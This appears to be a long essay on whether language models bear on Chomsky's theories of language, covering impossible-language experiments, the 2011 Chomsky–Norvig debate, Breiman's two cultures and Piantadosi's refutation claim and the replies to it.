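Bowers and Mitchell accept that some altered languages are hard for language models but deny that this is evidence about human limits. A random shuffle has no structure to learn. A fixed shuffle has a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, so the model has to learn many artificial languages instead of one, and any theory would predict that this takes longer. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so it is no surprise that some languages are hard for models. They give more weight to the finding that models can easily learn some languages that humans supposedly cannot, which in their view rules the models out as models of people.

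They are right about random shuffles and partly right about fixed ones. But their theorem also counts against Chomsky, since the Times essay described language models as "unlimited in what they can 'learn'". They assume in their main argument that humans could not learn the easy altered languages, but nobody has tested whether children could learn one of them, reversed English.

Kallini and colleagues explain the difficulty more specifically by saying that models benefit from information locality. In real languages, words that help to predict each other, such as "messy" and "bookshelf", tend to be close together. A fixed shuffle can put them at opposite ends of a sentence, where they are less useful to a model that predicts one token at a time. Kallini and colleagues think that people share this bias because they also process speech as it arrives.

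According to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), a 2025 experiment tested this idea with languages that were equally predictable overall. Models did worse on those in which the nearest symbols gave less information about the next one. This answers part of Bowers and Mitchell's objection, because complexity, measured as overall unpredictability, cannot explain the difference. But the result supports only a preference for nearby words and is not evidence about phrases, which Chomsky's side considers essential.

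Tim Hunter made this point in a 2025 article, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (a constituent is a phrase). In the most important comparison, the natural language puts the marker right after the verb and the impossible one puts it four words later. The languages differ both in how the rule works and in how far the marker is from the verb. GPT-2 might do better on the natural language only because the marker is closer.

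A fairer natural language for comparison would also put the marker at a distance from the verb, but phrase structure would determine its place. For example, the marker could come after the object, however long the object is, as in "He clean his old bookshelf S every Sunday" and "He clean his very messy old wooden bookshelf S every Sunday". Under the counting rule, these would be "He clean his old bookshelf every S Sunday" and "He clean his very messy old S wooden bookshelf every Sunday". If a model learned the first language more easily even when the average distance was the same in both, that would be evidence of a bias towards phrases. Kallini and colleagues showed only that GPT-2 learned a marker right after the verb more easily than one placed by counting.

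The remaining differences may also shrink as models grow. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models learned shuffled, reversed and marker-moving languages as long as the altered text kept the meaning, and that they were less sensitive to linguistic structure. This supports Chomsky's complaint about systems that are too strong, because adding parameters made the models less like his picture of a human learner. But the comparison with children depends on what a model learns from as many words as a child hears, and a small model trained on limited text is closer to that situation than a large one.

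### Word order without examples

Another approach is to remove the evidence for a real pattern and see whether models still prefer it. English speakers say "these two fluffy dogs", and some languages use the mirror image, "dogs fluffy two these". In both, the adjective is closest to the noun, followed by the number and then "these". This order matches the meaning, since "two" counts the fluffy dogs and "these" picks out the two. In one survey, 472 of 576 languages (82%) had orders of this kind.

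People seem to prefer word orders that match the meaning, even without examples of them. In 2014, Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught people an artificial language in which each noun had only one modifier. When the learners later had to use two modifiers together, most put them in an order that matches the meaning.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar test. They took 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia text and split every noun phrase that combined a demonstrative ("this", "these"), a number or adjectives into phrases that had only one of these, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained transformers of three sizes on this text and tested them on 150 pairs such as "these two dogs" and "two these dogs".

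The smallest model gave the English order the higher probability in 76% of pairs, the middle one in 73% and the largest in 70%. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested one proposed explanation, that learners put a modifier closer to the noun if it has a stronger statistical connection with that noun. Adjectives have stronger connections with nouns than numbers or demonstratives do, but the strength of the connection predicted the models' choices only 52–54% of the time.

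The models' preference was strongest for demonstratives with numbers, at 94% in the two smaller models, whereas people's is strongest for demonstratives with adjectives. The researchers left "the" and "a" in place, so the text still contained phrases such as "the two dogs". A model that treated "these" much like "the" could have learned from such phrases to put "these" first, without using meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because phrases such as "the fluffy dogs" should have had the same effect with adjectives, yet the preference for "these fluffy dogs" was the weakest of all. Still, the study shows that a network can come to prefer a common human word order without direct examples or a built-in rule for it.

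Which languages a model learns easily also depends on how researchers train it. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained models on artificial languages with common and rare combinations of word-order features. Starting with simpler sentences, as children roughly do, substantially changed which languages the models appeared to favour. Results from a model trained on randomly ordered text may therefore be a misleading guide to which languages the same network would favour if it saw simpler sentences first.

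### Five-wheeled cars

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks that linguists have concentrated on the wrong question. At an MIT panel in October 2023, published by the university's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), he said that language is about conveying meaning and that Chomsky ignored this. For most people, he said, a large part of understanding a car "would be understanding how the engine works that makes it go". He imagined someone who insists that the real question is why there are cars with three or four wheels, "but you never get a five-wheel car". In Hinton's view, Chomsky similarly wanted to know why certain constructions are impossible, and avoided "the basic issue of, how does language mean".

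The blog post *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024) collects several of Hinton's blunter remarks. In one from April 2024, he called the theory that language is not learned "just nuts" and said that large networks had learned language from random weights and a lot of data, without any innate structure.

If the car analogy holds, then even if language models learn impossible languages, this matters much less than Chomsky thinks, because a model could explain how language conveys meaning without explaining why some languages do not exist. That is a fair point about priorities, but Chomsky's question is also scientific. Explaining why cars don't have five wheels would involve steering, stability and cost, so someone who could explain it would know a good deal about how cars work.

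Some linguists explain the missing languages in this way. Kallini and colleagues cite work by Michael Hahn, Dan Jurafsky and Futrell, who showed in 2020 that common word-order patterns can arise when a language balances simplicity against ambiguity. If such explanations also cover the rules that Chomsky considers impossible, Hinton's question and Chomsky's would have partly the same answer. So far these explanations mostly cover tendencies, such as where languages put "on", not the absence of counting rules.

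### Who decides what is impossible

Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, as Kallini and colleagues acknowledge. They treat impossibility as a continuum, with random shuffles, which they think no one could learn, at one end and the counting rules near the other. Linguists often call the counting rules impossible, but they seem less obviously so. Kallini and colleagues argue that even a language with completely free word order would not mix words from different clauses as a random shuffle does.

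Moro and colleagues define impossible languages as those with rules based on linear order instead of phrases. Ziv and colleagues define them as hypothetical languages that violate innate biases specific to language. Under the second definition, one has to know the innate biases before identifying an impossible language, so a list of impossible languages cannot be independent evidence that the biases exist.

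It is uncertain which languages are impossible, as fully reversed English shows. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that full reversal does not conflict with hierarchical structure. A reversed English sentence keeps its phrases, and the order inside them changes much as it does between English and Japanese, where verbs follow their objects. Ziv and colleagues call reversed English impossible because it would disrupt the rules for pronouns and words like "herself", but in Chomsky's own theory those rules depend mainly on positions in the tree, which reversal does not change. If reversed English is a possible language, or close to one, then models that learn it easily are not evidence against Futrell and Mahowald.

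The absence of a rule from all known languages also does not show that the rule is impossible. Ziv and colleagues give the example of an English in which speakers say every sentence four times. No language works like this, probably because the repetition would waste time. Communication, migration and historical accident also affect which languages exist.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose to start without defining impossible languages. Researchers would begin with clear cases, counting every known language as possible and patterns with no predictable structure as impossible. They would train models on matched pairs, work out which biases produce the differences, and then change the models to separate the clear cases better. For example, Kallini and Potts suggest weakening a model's nearly perfect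 memory for earlier words, which might strengthen its preference for nearby ones. They hope that a model's difficulty with a disputed language could eventually be evidence that the language is impossible for people.

Kallini and Potts also suggest dropping the idea that a learner either learns a language or doesn't. Language models have no obvious point at which they have learned a language, and Kallini and Potts think human learning is gradual too. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study with them, agree that the pattern of successes and failures matters more than a single pass or fail. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, but it abandons Chomsky's question of whether the mind excludes some languages altogether.

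The proposal also risks circularity. If researchers adjust a model until it separates the languages they have already labelled, its classification of a new language will partly reflect those labels. Pairs like Hunter's would be a good place to start, because both sides already agree that a rule based on phrases is possible and one that counts words is not.

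## Chomsky and Norvig in 2011

Chomsky thinks the point of science is to know why things happen, and he applied this standard to statistical models in May 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By this standard, a model that learned exactly the languages that children can learn would fall short if no one knew why it did. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied within a month in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. They mainly disagree about what counts as success in science.

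### Bees on videotape

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who chaired the panel, asked Chomsky and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky about the growing use of probabilities learned from large amounts of data. Only Chomsky had time to answer. According to the transcript in InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, he said that statistical work on language had produced "some successes, but a lot of failures".

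The successes Chomsky knew of combined statistics with some basic property of language. His example was how children find the words in continuous speech. In 1955 he had assumed they could do it by noticing how predictable each sound is. After "kanga", a listener can guess what comes next, but after "kangaroo" almost any word could follow, so the drop in predictability marks the end of a word. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes each word has one main stress, and better still with information about the intonation of phrases.

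Chomsky said that other researchers ignored the structure of language and counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he called "novel in the history of science". He said one could study bees this way, by videotaping swarms and analysing the tapes statistically. This would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but they wouldn't care, because they are not trying to predict swarms. One could also replace physics with videotapes of whatever happens outside a window, he said, and make better predictions than any physics department, which studies idealized cases such as balls rolling down frictionless planes.

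Norvig quotes this answer but leaves out the passage about finding words, which comes between the failures and the new notion of success. The omission matters because Norvig wants a probabilistic model that covers syntax and meaning as well as words, which is close to the combination Chomsky had just praised. They disagree about where the structure comes from. Chomsky attributes it to universal grammar, while Norvig thinks nobody knows whether the innate ability is specific to language.

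Norvig reads Chomsky as making five points and answers each:

| Chomsky's view, according to Norvig | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical models succeed as engineering, which is irrelevant to science. | Engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically right. |
| Modelling linguistic facts accurately is like collecting butterflies. Science looks for principles. | Science needs both facts and theories, and gathering facts has always been most of the work. |
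| The models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can understand billions of parameters one by one, but one can study where a model succeeds and fails, and how it improves with data. |
| The models work in the wrong way. People turn a meaning into a tree and the tree into words, without probabilities. | Word chains are inadequate, but so are trees without probabilities. A listener has to work out the likeliest meaning of a noisy signal. |
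| Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so it must be innate. | Gold's theorem has nothing to do with the task children face. |

Chomsky addressed the point about noisy signals a year later in an interview with Katz (2012) for The Atlantic, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He said he had nothing against probability theory, but that infants do not use statistics to pick speech out of the surrounding noise, because an ape could do roughly the same statistics and does not pick out speech. This shows at most that statistics are not enough. In his own example of finding words, the child uses statistics and a constraint together.

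To support the claim about engineering, Norvig points out that statistical models dominate language technology and earn trillions of dollars a year, while products based on Chomsky's theories earn well under a billion. That dominance is some evidence that the models capture something about language. The revenue adds little evidence, since a search engine can make a lot of money even if it works nothing like a human speaker.

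The disagreement is partly about words. Norvig uses "statistical" for any model that people fit to data, whether or not it involves probabilities. Newton's law of gravitation is statistical in this sense because physicists estimate its constant from experiments, even though it gives exact forces. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature, summarises the motions of molecules too numerous to track, and gives both good predictions and insight. Chomsky presumably objects to neither law. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) likewise traces an apparent disagreement about probability to Chomsky's imprecise use of such terms.

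### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig thinks that Chomsky is really objecting to what the statistician Leo Breiman called algorithmic modelling. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture, whom he put at 98%, assume that a fairly simple process produced their data, such as a weighted sum of several variables plus random noise, and use the data to estimate its parameters. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function, however complicated, that makes accurate predictions on data they did not use to build it.

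Breiman objected that the first culture draws conclusions about the model, which may represent nature poorly. Many models can also fit the same data about equally well. Choosing the best five of 30 variables, for example, means comparing about 140,000 models. Often several have errors within 1% of the lowest, but each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

Breiman advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and "then try to understand why". In one of his examples, he used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables recorded for each. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model, reduced this to 17.4%. Variables 7 and 11 appeared most important in that model, but a model with only those two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive. Breiman's own method, the random forest, lets many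 decision trees vote, and its error rate was 12.3%. To see which variables it depended on, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%.

So the model that was harder to read gave better information about the patients, which is a good answer to the charge that complex models give no insight. The insight is limited, though, because a variable can predict survival without causing it. In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Brad Efron objected that prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient and that the whole point of science is "to open up black boxes". Rudin (2025) rejects the choice between the two cultures and argues that causality, simplicity and accuracy are all attainable without the limitations that worried Breiman.

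### Nine judges shaking hands

Norvig uses an example about the United States Supreme Court to explain what insight adds to accuracy. When the court convenes, each justice present shakes hands with every other. The problem is to find the number of handshakes if *n* justices attend, where *n* is from 0 to 9.

- **A formula.** Each of the *n* justices shakes *n* − 1 hands. This counts every handshake twice, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For nine justices it is 9 × 8 / 2 = 36.
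- **A sum.** Rank the justices by seniority and count only each one's handshakes with those more junior. For nine justices this gives 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36.
- **A table.** Look up the answer:

| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Norvig calls these the same theory because they give the same answer in every possible case, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the theory. But he agrees that the formula and the sum are more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice, because both then give 45 and the table has no entry for ten justices.

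The reasoning behind the formula also applies to cases the formula doesn't cover. After a hockey game, each player shakes hands with every opponent, so two groups of nine exchange 9 × 9 = 81 handshakes. The total doesn't need to be halved, because counting from one side counts each handshake once. The reasoning also applies to a crowd in which only some people shake hands. Each handshake adds one to two people's counts, so the counts add up to an even number. The number of people who shook an odd number of hands must therefore be even, which Norvig mentions as something one could prove about the audience at MIT.

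This concedes a lot to Chomsky. Three equally accurate accounts differ greatly in what one can do with them next, and that difference is much of what Chomsky means by explanation. They are the same theory only if a theory is just its outputs. The equivalent in linguistics would be grammars that generate the same sentences, and Chomsky had argued since 1965 that choosing between such grammars is a scientific question.

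The example allows for learning from data to produce more than a table. A program might detect that the entries rise by 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and correctly predict 45 for ten justices. But for 18 hockey players it would give 153 instead of 81, because the pattern gives no way to exclude the 72 handshakes within the two groups.

Norvig also gives "I before E except after C" as an example of a simple rule that seems insightful but is wrong. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber those like "receive". He says that a table of four-letter sequences could be ten times more accurate at spelling but would offer no concise insight into how spelling works. Such insight would require a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages words came from.

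### Prediction as evidence

Chomsky's word-finding example suggests that he accepts prediction as a test. He gave up his 1955 assumption because it put word boundaries in the wrong places in English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites a stronger claim by the philosopher Ryan Nefdt, that explanation in linguistics requires prediction.

How much a successful prediction proves depends on how new the case is, as the statistician D. R. Cox argued against Breiman. Cox accepted that a black box may do best when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting. But the available data bear only indirectly on how many fewer people would get cancer if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and a forecast of that number is very uncertain without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about cases of this kind.

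Astronomy has had both kinds of success. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's records how the planets move, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's mechanics then explained Kepler's laws and applied to much else. Fitting patterns to a mass of observations is therefore not new in science, and in the 2012 interview Chomsky acknowledged that there had been "things like it in the past". Norvig tried to show that science normally works this way. He reviewed one issue each of the journals Science and Cell, along with the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged all of the work to be more about accurate modelling than about insight. He made these judgments alone and admits that he may have been biased.

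In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force acting on a planet. A network that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should extend these examples correctly, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for the law of gravity that best described its predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each part of the data.

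This is good evidence for Chomsky's view that accurate prediction need not involve the underlying principles. But a harder prediction exposed the failure, so the result does not show that prediction is worthless as a test. It also does not show what language models have learned, because a network trained only on orbits may have had little need to represent forces.

### Bees, friction and missing pronouns

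The linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken courses from Chomsky, discussed the exchange on the blog Language Log. In *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, he judged Norvig's account of Chomsky's views mostly accurate and compared the new statistical tools to the microscope and the telescope. A few days later, in *Straw men and Bee Science*, he separated two arguments that Chomsky conflates. One is that science aims at explanation, and the other is that scientists should rely on contrived experiments far removed from natural conditions.

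Liberman largely accepts the first but thinks the study of bees is a poor example of the second. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, began that work because he had watched bees among flowers and did not believe a scientist's laboratory finding that they were colour-blind. His student Martin Lindauer recorded in detail how one bee spent each of the 25 days of its life. In 2005, researchers tracked 17 bees by radar, with a transponder glued to each, and Liberman suspects they would gladly have tracked thousands. Liberman is right about the methods, but his history also supports Chomsky on the goal, because these scientists collected observations to explain how bees find their way and divide their work.

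Chomsky defends leaving things out on the grounds that every science does it. In the interview with Katz, he said that a biologist studying digestion first looks for the basic principles, rather than starting with people who have stomach flu, and adds the other influences later. Norvig replies that physicists may ignore friction in a particular problem but still regard it as part of physics, whereas Chomsky puts what people actually say off limits. That overstates Chomsky's position, since the sentence Norvig quotes from *Aspects* allows the observed use of language as evidence, though not as the subject matter of linguistics.

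Physicists can safely ignore friction because they can also add it back into their calculations. They can measure it separately, and a ball on a smoother plane behaves more like the ideal one. Memory limits could play the same role in linguistics. If they explain why people cannot follow deeply nested sentences, then people should do better with a pencil and paper, and a theory of memory should predict which sentences they cannot follow. Without an independent account of the factor they are leaving out, linguists can attribute any fact that doesn't fit their theory to "performance".

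Norvig uses dropped pronouns as an example of a fact that is awkward for Chomsky's theory. A Spanish speaker says "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", with no word for "I". In the 1980s Chomsky proposed that each language has a setting that either allows or forbids this, and that English forbids it. Norvig objects that English speakers drop pronouns too, as in "Can't complain". A defender could answer that English speakers do this mainly at the start of a sentence. They don't say "She thinks can't complain", while Spanish speakers drop the pronoun in both positions. The languages do differ, but a single on-off setting does not fully describe the difference, and finding this out requires attention to what people actually say.

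### Tides and "why" questions

Norvig also compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, an American television host who argued for the existence of God in January 2011 by saying that nobody can explain why the tide goes in and out. Critics pointed out that gravity explains it. Norvig imagines O'Reilly answering that he wants to know why there is gravity, or a moon. Norvig writes that such questions are addressed by "mythmaking, religion or philosophy, not by science", and says Chomsky completely agrees with O'Reilly because both care about the deep whys.

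Norvig's comparison of Chomsky to O'Reilly is unfair. Someone with enough records of past tides could predict the next ones without knowing about gravity, but gravity explains why there are usually two high tides a day and why the highest come when the sun and moon line up. Chomsky wants this kind of explanation for language. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer. He wants to know why, and his answer is that the mind's system for sentence structure does not use word order. That may be wrong, but experiments can bear on it, unlike O'Reilly's question. Norvig's suggestion that Chomsky is a bit of a mystic is unfair for the same reason.

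Norvig's claim is stronger if he means that science can succeed without answering every "why". Several readers of Language Log observed that Newton described how gravity acts without explaining what causes it. His law still explains the tides, so a law can explain one phenomenon while only describing another.

### Looking inside the network

In 2011, Norvig could suggest only that researchers study a large model from outside, by seeing where it succeeds and fails. Researchers can now also examine a model's internal workings, as in the experiment where changing BERT's internal numbers changed the verbs it predicted. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular pieces of text. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, and worked out which features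 influenced which.

In one case the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". They could therefore explain the wording of the whole line by saying that the model had selected a rhyme in advance and written towards it. This goes beyond predicting the model's output, because the researchers identified a cause and tested it by changing it.

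Such explanations are still partial. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of work. The readable approximation can also behave differently from the network it stands in for. Vafa and colleagues add that understanding how a network works internally may not reveal how it will behave on new data.

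Tracing a sentence through a trained network also does not explain why training produced that mechanism instead of another, a question closer to the one Chomsky asks about children. It explains only the network. Finding out whether a human poet picks the rhyme first takes experiments on poets.

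## Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Chomsky

In 2011, Norvig argued that the success of language technology was evidence that statistical models capture something true about language. Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went much further in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he argued that such models undermine virtually every strong claim for innate grammar. He posted the paper on LingBuzz, an online linguistics archive. Several linguists replied within months, and he answered them in a postscript that summer.

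### A trained network as a theory

Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. It wrote about a colony that builds a ship out of twigs and arms it with miniature torpedoes. The story was grammatical and coherent, and a Google search found no match for its opening. He took this as evidence that the model had learned how English works, since it could not simply be repeating text.

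He then claimed that the trained model is itself a theory of language, and explained this with an example from physics. A physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance as 1/r or as 1/r². One formula covers both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If α is 1, only the first term remains, and if α is 0, only the second. Suppose the physicist measures a force of 0.25 at distance 2 and 0.0625 at distance 4. Only α = 0 fits both measurements, so by fitting a parameter the physicist has chosen the inverse-square law over the other theory.

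A neural network is like this formula but with billions of parameters, and it can represent a vast range of possible theories, most of which nobody has written down. Training searches for the theory that makes the text most probable. Piantadosi admits that nobody can yet tell from the trained network what that theory is. He compares this to a time when doctors knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why.

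Piantadosi argues that this theory conflicts with Chomsky's at almost every point. The network uses the same numbers to represent grammar and meaning, whereas Chomsky studies grammar separately. It works with probabilities and stores many fixed phrases alongside general patterns. Its designers built in none of the principles that generative linguists had proposed as innate, such as island constraints.

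Piantadosi also thinks that the puzzle about question formation assumes that speakers make questions out of statements. The problem of which "is" to move arises only if they do, and a model that predicts text probably doesn't. But most of the puzzle remains, because a learner who produces questions directly still has to arrive at "Is the man who is tall happy?" from a sample that contains almost no questions like it.

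### Where the argument is weakest

The inference from ChatGPT to children has five steps:

1. Large language models use English grammar about as well as people do.
2. A system that does this contains a theory of English grammar, whatever form the theory takes.
3. The models learned it by predicting text, without built-in principles of grammar.
4. So a learner can acquire a grammar without innate principles of grammar.
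5. So there is no good reason to think that children have such principles.

It is now hard to dispute that the best models meet the first condition for English. If they do, then some learner can acquire a language without innate grammar, whether or not one calls the network a theory. The argument depends most on its last step, from what some learner can do to what children do.

That step would be sound if the case for innate grammar had been that no learner could acquire a language without it, however much text it was given. Some linguists did argue this, and Piantadosi cites a textbook from his undergraduate days that claims to prove that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite system. Language models are good evidence against that claim. But the poverty of the stimulus argument is about the limited speech that children hear, and Piantadosi concedes that the models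 are trained on at least a few thousand times as much language.

Piantadosi gives two reasons to expect this gap to close. A 2020 study found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words already encode most features of syntax and meaning, so models probably learn other things from the remaining billions of words, such as facts about the world. He also expected training methods to improve, and he "preregistered" a prediction that learning from small amounts of data would succeed "with small architectural tweaks".

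Piantadosi's claim is partly right so far. Models trained on 10 million words have scored 81% on a broad grammar test, but they have not learned the rule for yes/no questions from the amount of speech a child hears. His argument is therefore stronger for the common patterns of English than for the rare ones Chomsky based his case on.

### What Chomsky's side had claimed

Milway summarises Piantadosi's argument as an attack on the claim that data and statistics alone can never simulate adult competence, and replies that Chomsky never made that claim. He also calls Piantadosi's title a category error, arguing that an approach is neither true nor false and so can't be refuted. Piantadosi answers that people commonly speak of the refutation of behaviourism, often crediting it to Chomsky, and that refuting an approach means showing that its core assumptions probably don't work.

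The first objection matters more, and the record is mixed. Chomsky said in interviews that more data might improve such systems. But Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 review he co-wrote, which claimed that statistical methods without built-in structure could not tell a good question ("How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?") from a bad one ("How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"). In 2011, Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than models that look at pairs of words. So Chomsky and his colleagues did make predictions about what statistical learners could not do, and Piantadosi was entitled to test them.

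In one test, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and got results such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully". Milway observes that none of the ten is wholly meaningless, and concludes that the model cannot separate grammar from meaning as people can. Piantadosi replies that the sentences copy the structure of the original, and that nobody had checked whether people given the same request would write nonsense. His reply is reasonable, since a request for sentences "like this" does not specify which feature to copy.

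### Same behaviour, different workings

In a one-page reply titled "Modern Language Models Refute Nothing", Jon Rawski and a co-author accused Piantadosi of a logical error. Swimming makes you wet, but someone who is wet may only have taken a shower. Likewise, a model that works as people do would behave as people do, but similar behaviour doesn't prove similar workings. Piantadosi agrees that his argument is not a deduction, but says that very little in science is, and that a successful prediction makes a theory more probable.

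How strongly a language model's fluency supports the idea that it learns grammar in much the same way as people depends on how likely it would be to become fluent if the idea were false. Suppose someone gives the idea a 10% chance, and that models would certainly become fluent if it were true. If models that learn quite differently would also become fluent half the time, seeing a fluent model raises the 10% to only 18%. If they would become fluent just one time in twenty, it rises to 69%.

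Kodner and colleagues think different mechanisms often produce the same behaviour, as when two students get the same mark although one of them cheated. They believe language models often do well on grammar tests in a similar way, by using shortcuts the tests contain. In two thirds of the subject–verb agreement items in BLiMP, a widely used test, the verb comes right after its subject. In the rest, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the subject is always the first noun. A model that matched the verb to the first noun would score 100%.

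Young children learning the English past tense say "feeled" for "felt", and such errors make up 5–10% of what they produce. The opposite error, such as turning "wing" into "wang" by analogy with "sing" and "sang", accounts for about 0.2% in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks had failed to reproduce this imbalance in nearly forty years of attempts, even as their accuracy rose. This is better evidence than a low score would be that networks and children learn differently, because the two differ even where the networks are accurate. But it covers only networks tried by 2023, and Kodner and colleagues accept that the failure of one network cannot rule out all of them.

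Kodner and colleagues also deny that learning is possible in practice without strong limits on the grammars a learner considers. Piantadosi cites a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that a learner can find the right grammar among all those a computer could use, from correct examples alone. Kodner and colleagues point out that the learner in the proof performs calculations no computer can complete. They also note that the proof assumes the examples are drawn from a computable probability distribution, much as Horning's learner needed a random sample. They say that every known method of learning such a broad class of grammars requires infeasible amounts of time and data.

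Piantadosi answers that a large set of possibilities doesn't always require much data, because each bit of information can halve the set, so twenty bits are enough to pick one grammar out of a million. He adds that his laboratory's learner found key grammatical patterns from tiny samples. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Kodner and colleagues are talking about a guarantee of success on every language in the class, while Piantadosi's learner succeeds on simple languages because it prefers simple descriptions. Both accept that a learner needs some such preference but disagree about whether it has to be specific to language.

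### Whether a network can explain anything

Several critics accept the models' performance but deny that it amounts to a theory. Kodner and colleagues say that the gravity example confuses a theory with a tool for testing one, since classical mechanics supplied the two candidate laws and the fitting only chose between them. They instead compare language models to the neural networks that have become good at approximating the motion of three bodies that attract one another. No general formula predicts this motion, yet nobody proposes to replace mechanics with the networks. Piantadosi had offered hurricane forecasts as models that count as science, and Milway makes the similar point that those forecasts are based on equations that physicists worked out first.

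Piantadosi could reply that a network doesn't need candidates from outside because it can approximate almost any relationship. But although the transformer predicted planetary orbits accurately, researchers who looked for a law of gravity in its predictions found nonsense. The critics' analogies have a weakness too, because they assume generative grammar is as successful as mechanics. Physicists can calculate with their laws and check the results, but Piantadosi complains that generative linguists rarely turn their theories into working programs. He adds that none appears to have entered SyntaxGym, a public set of grammar tests on which a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%.

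Piantadosi also questions whether a theory has to be comprehensible. He notes that there may be no simple account of why a share has a particular price, and that physicists use quantum mechanics although they find it deeply counterintuitive. The second example doesn't help him much, because physicists can write down the equations of quantum mechanics and derive new predictions from them, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model.

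Piantadosi's criticism of Chomsky's own explanations is stronger. Chomsky derives much of grammar from merge, an operation that combines two elements into an unordered unit, and says that humans have merge because it is the simplest possible operation. Piantadosi asks why it should be simpler than, for example, backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. How simple an operation is depends on the terms used to describe it, and Chomsky gives no independent measure of simplicity. Merge does explain something, though. If its units have no internal order, grammatical rules cannot depend on counting words, which is testable.

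In December 2023, Bever and colleagues, including Chomsky, argued that a neural network is useful in psychology only if there is a theory of its inner workings that researchers can compare with a theory of the mind. They were commenting on an article about neural networks as models of vision, not replying to Piantadosi, but their objection applies to him. They give an example of a difference between people and ChatGPT that such a theory would have to explain. When one sentence says that a white rabbit jumps out of some bushes and the next says that "the animal" looks around and runs off, both people and ChatGPT take the rabbit and the animal to be the same. When the researchers reversed the sentences, only people took the rabbit and the animal to be different.

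Bever and colleagues say that nobody constrains networks to fit what linguists already know, because engineers value these networks for learning from raw text. They think this makes the networks "largely useless models for psychological research on language". Some researchers had tried such constraints, however. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks designed to process sentences as trees learn from somewhat less text, but still need far more than children do.

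### Gaps among the world's languages

Katzir argued in a 2023 reply that language models make no useful predictions about which patterns languages lack. Piantadosi answers three of his examples. One concerns questions with words like "what". Another is that no language has sound patterns that read the same in both directions, as palindromes do. The third concerns words such as "every" and "some", which linguists call conservative because, for example, you need to look only at dogs to check whether every dog barks. If "blick dogs bark" meant that everything that barks is a dog, you would have to check seals as well, and languages seem to have no such word in the position of "every".

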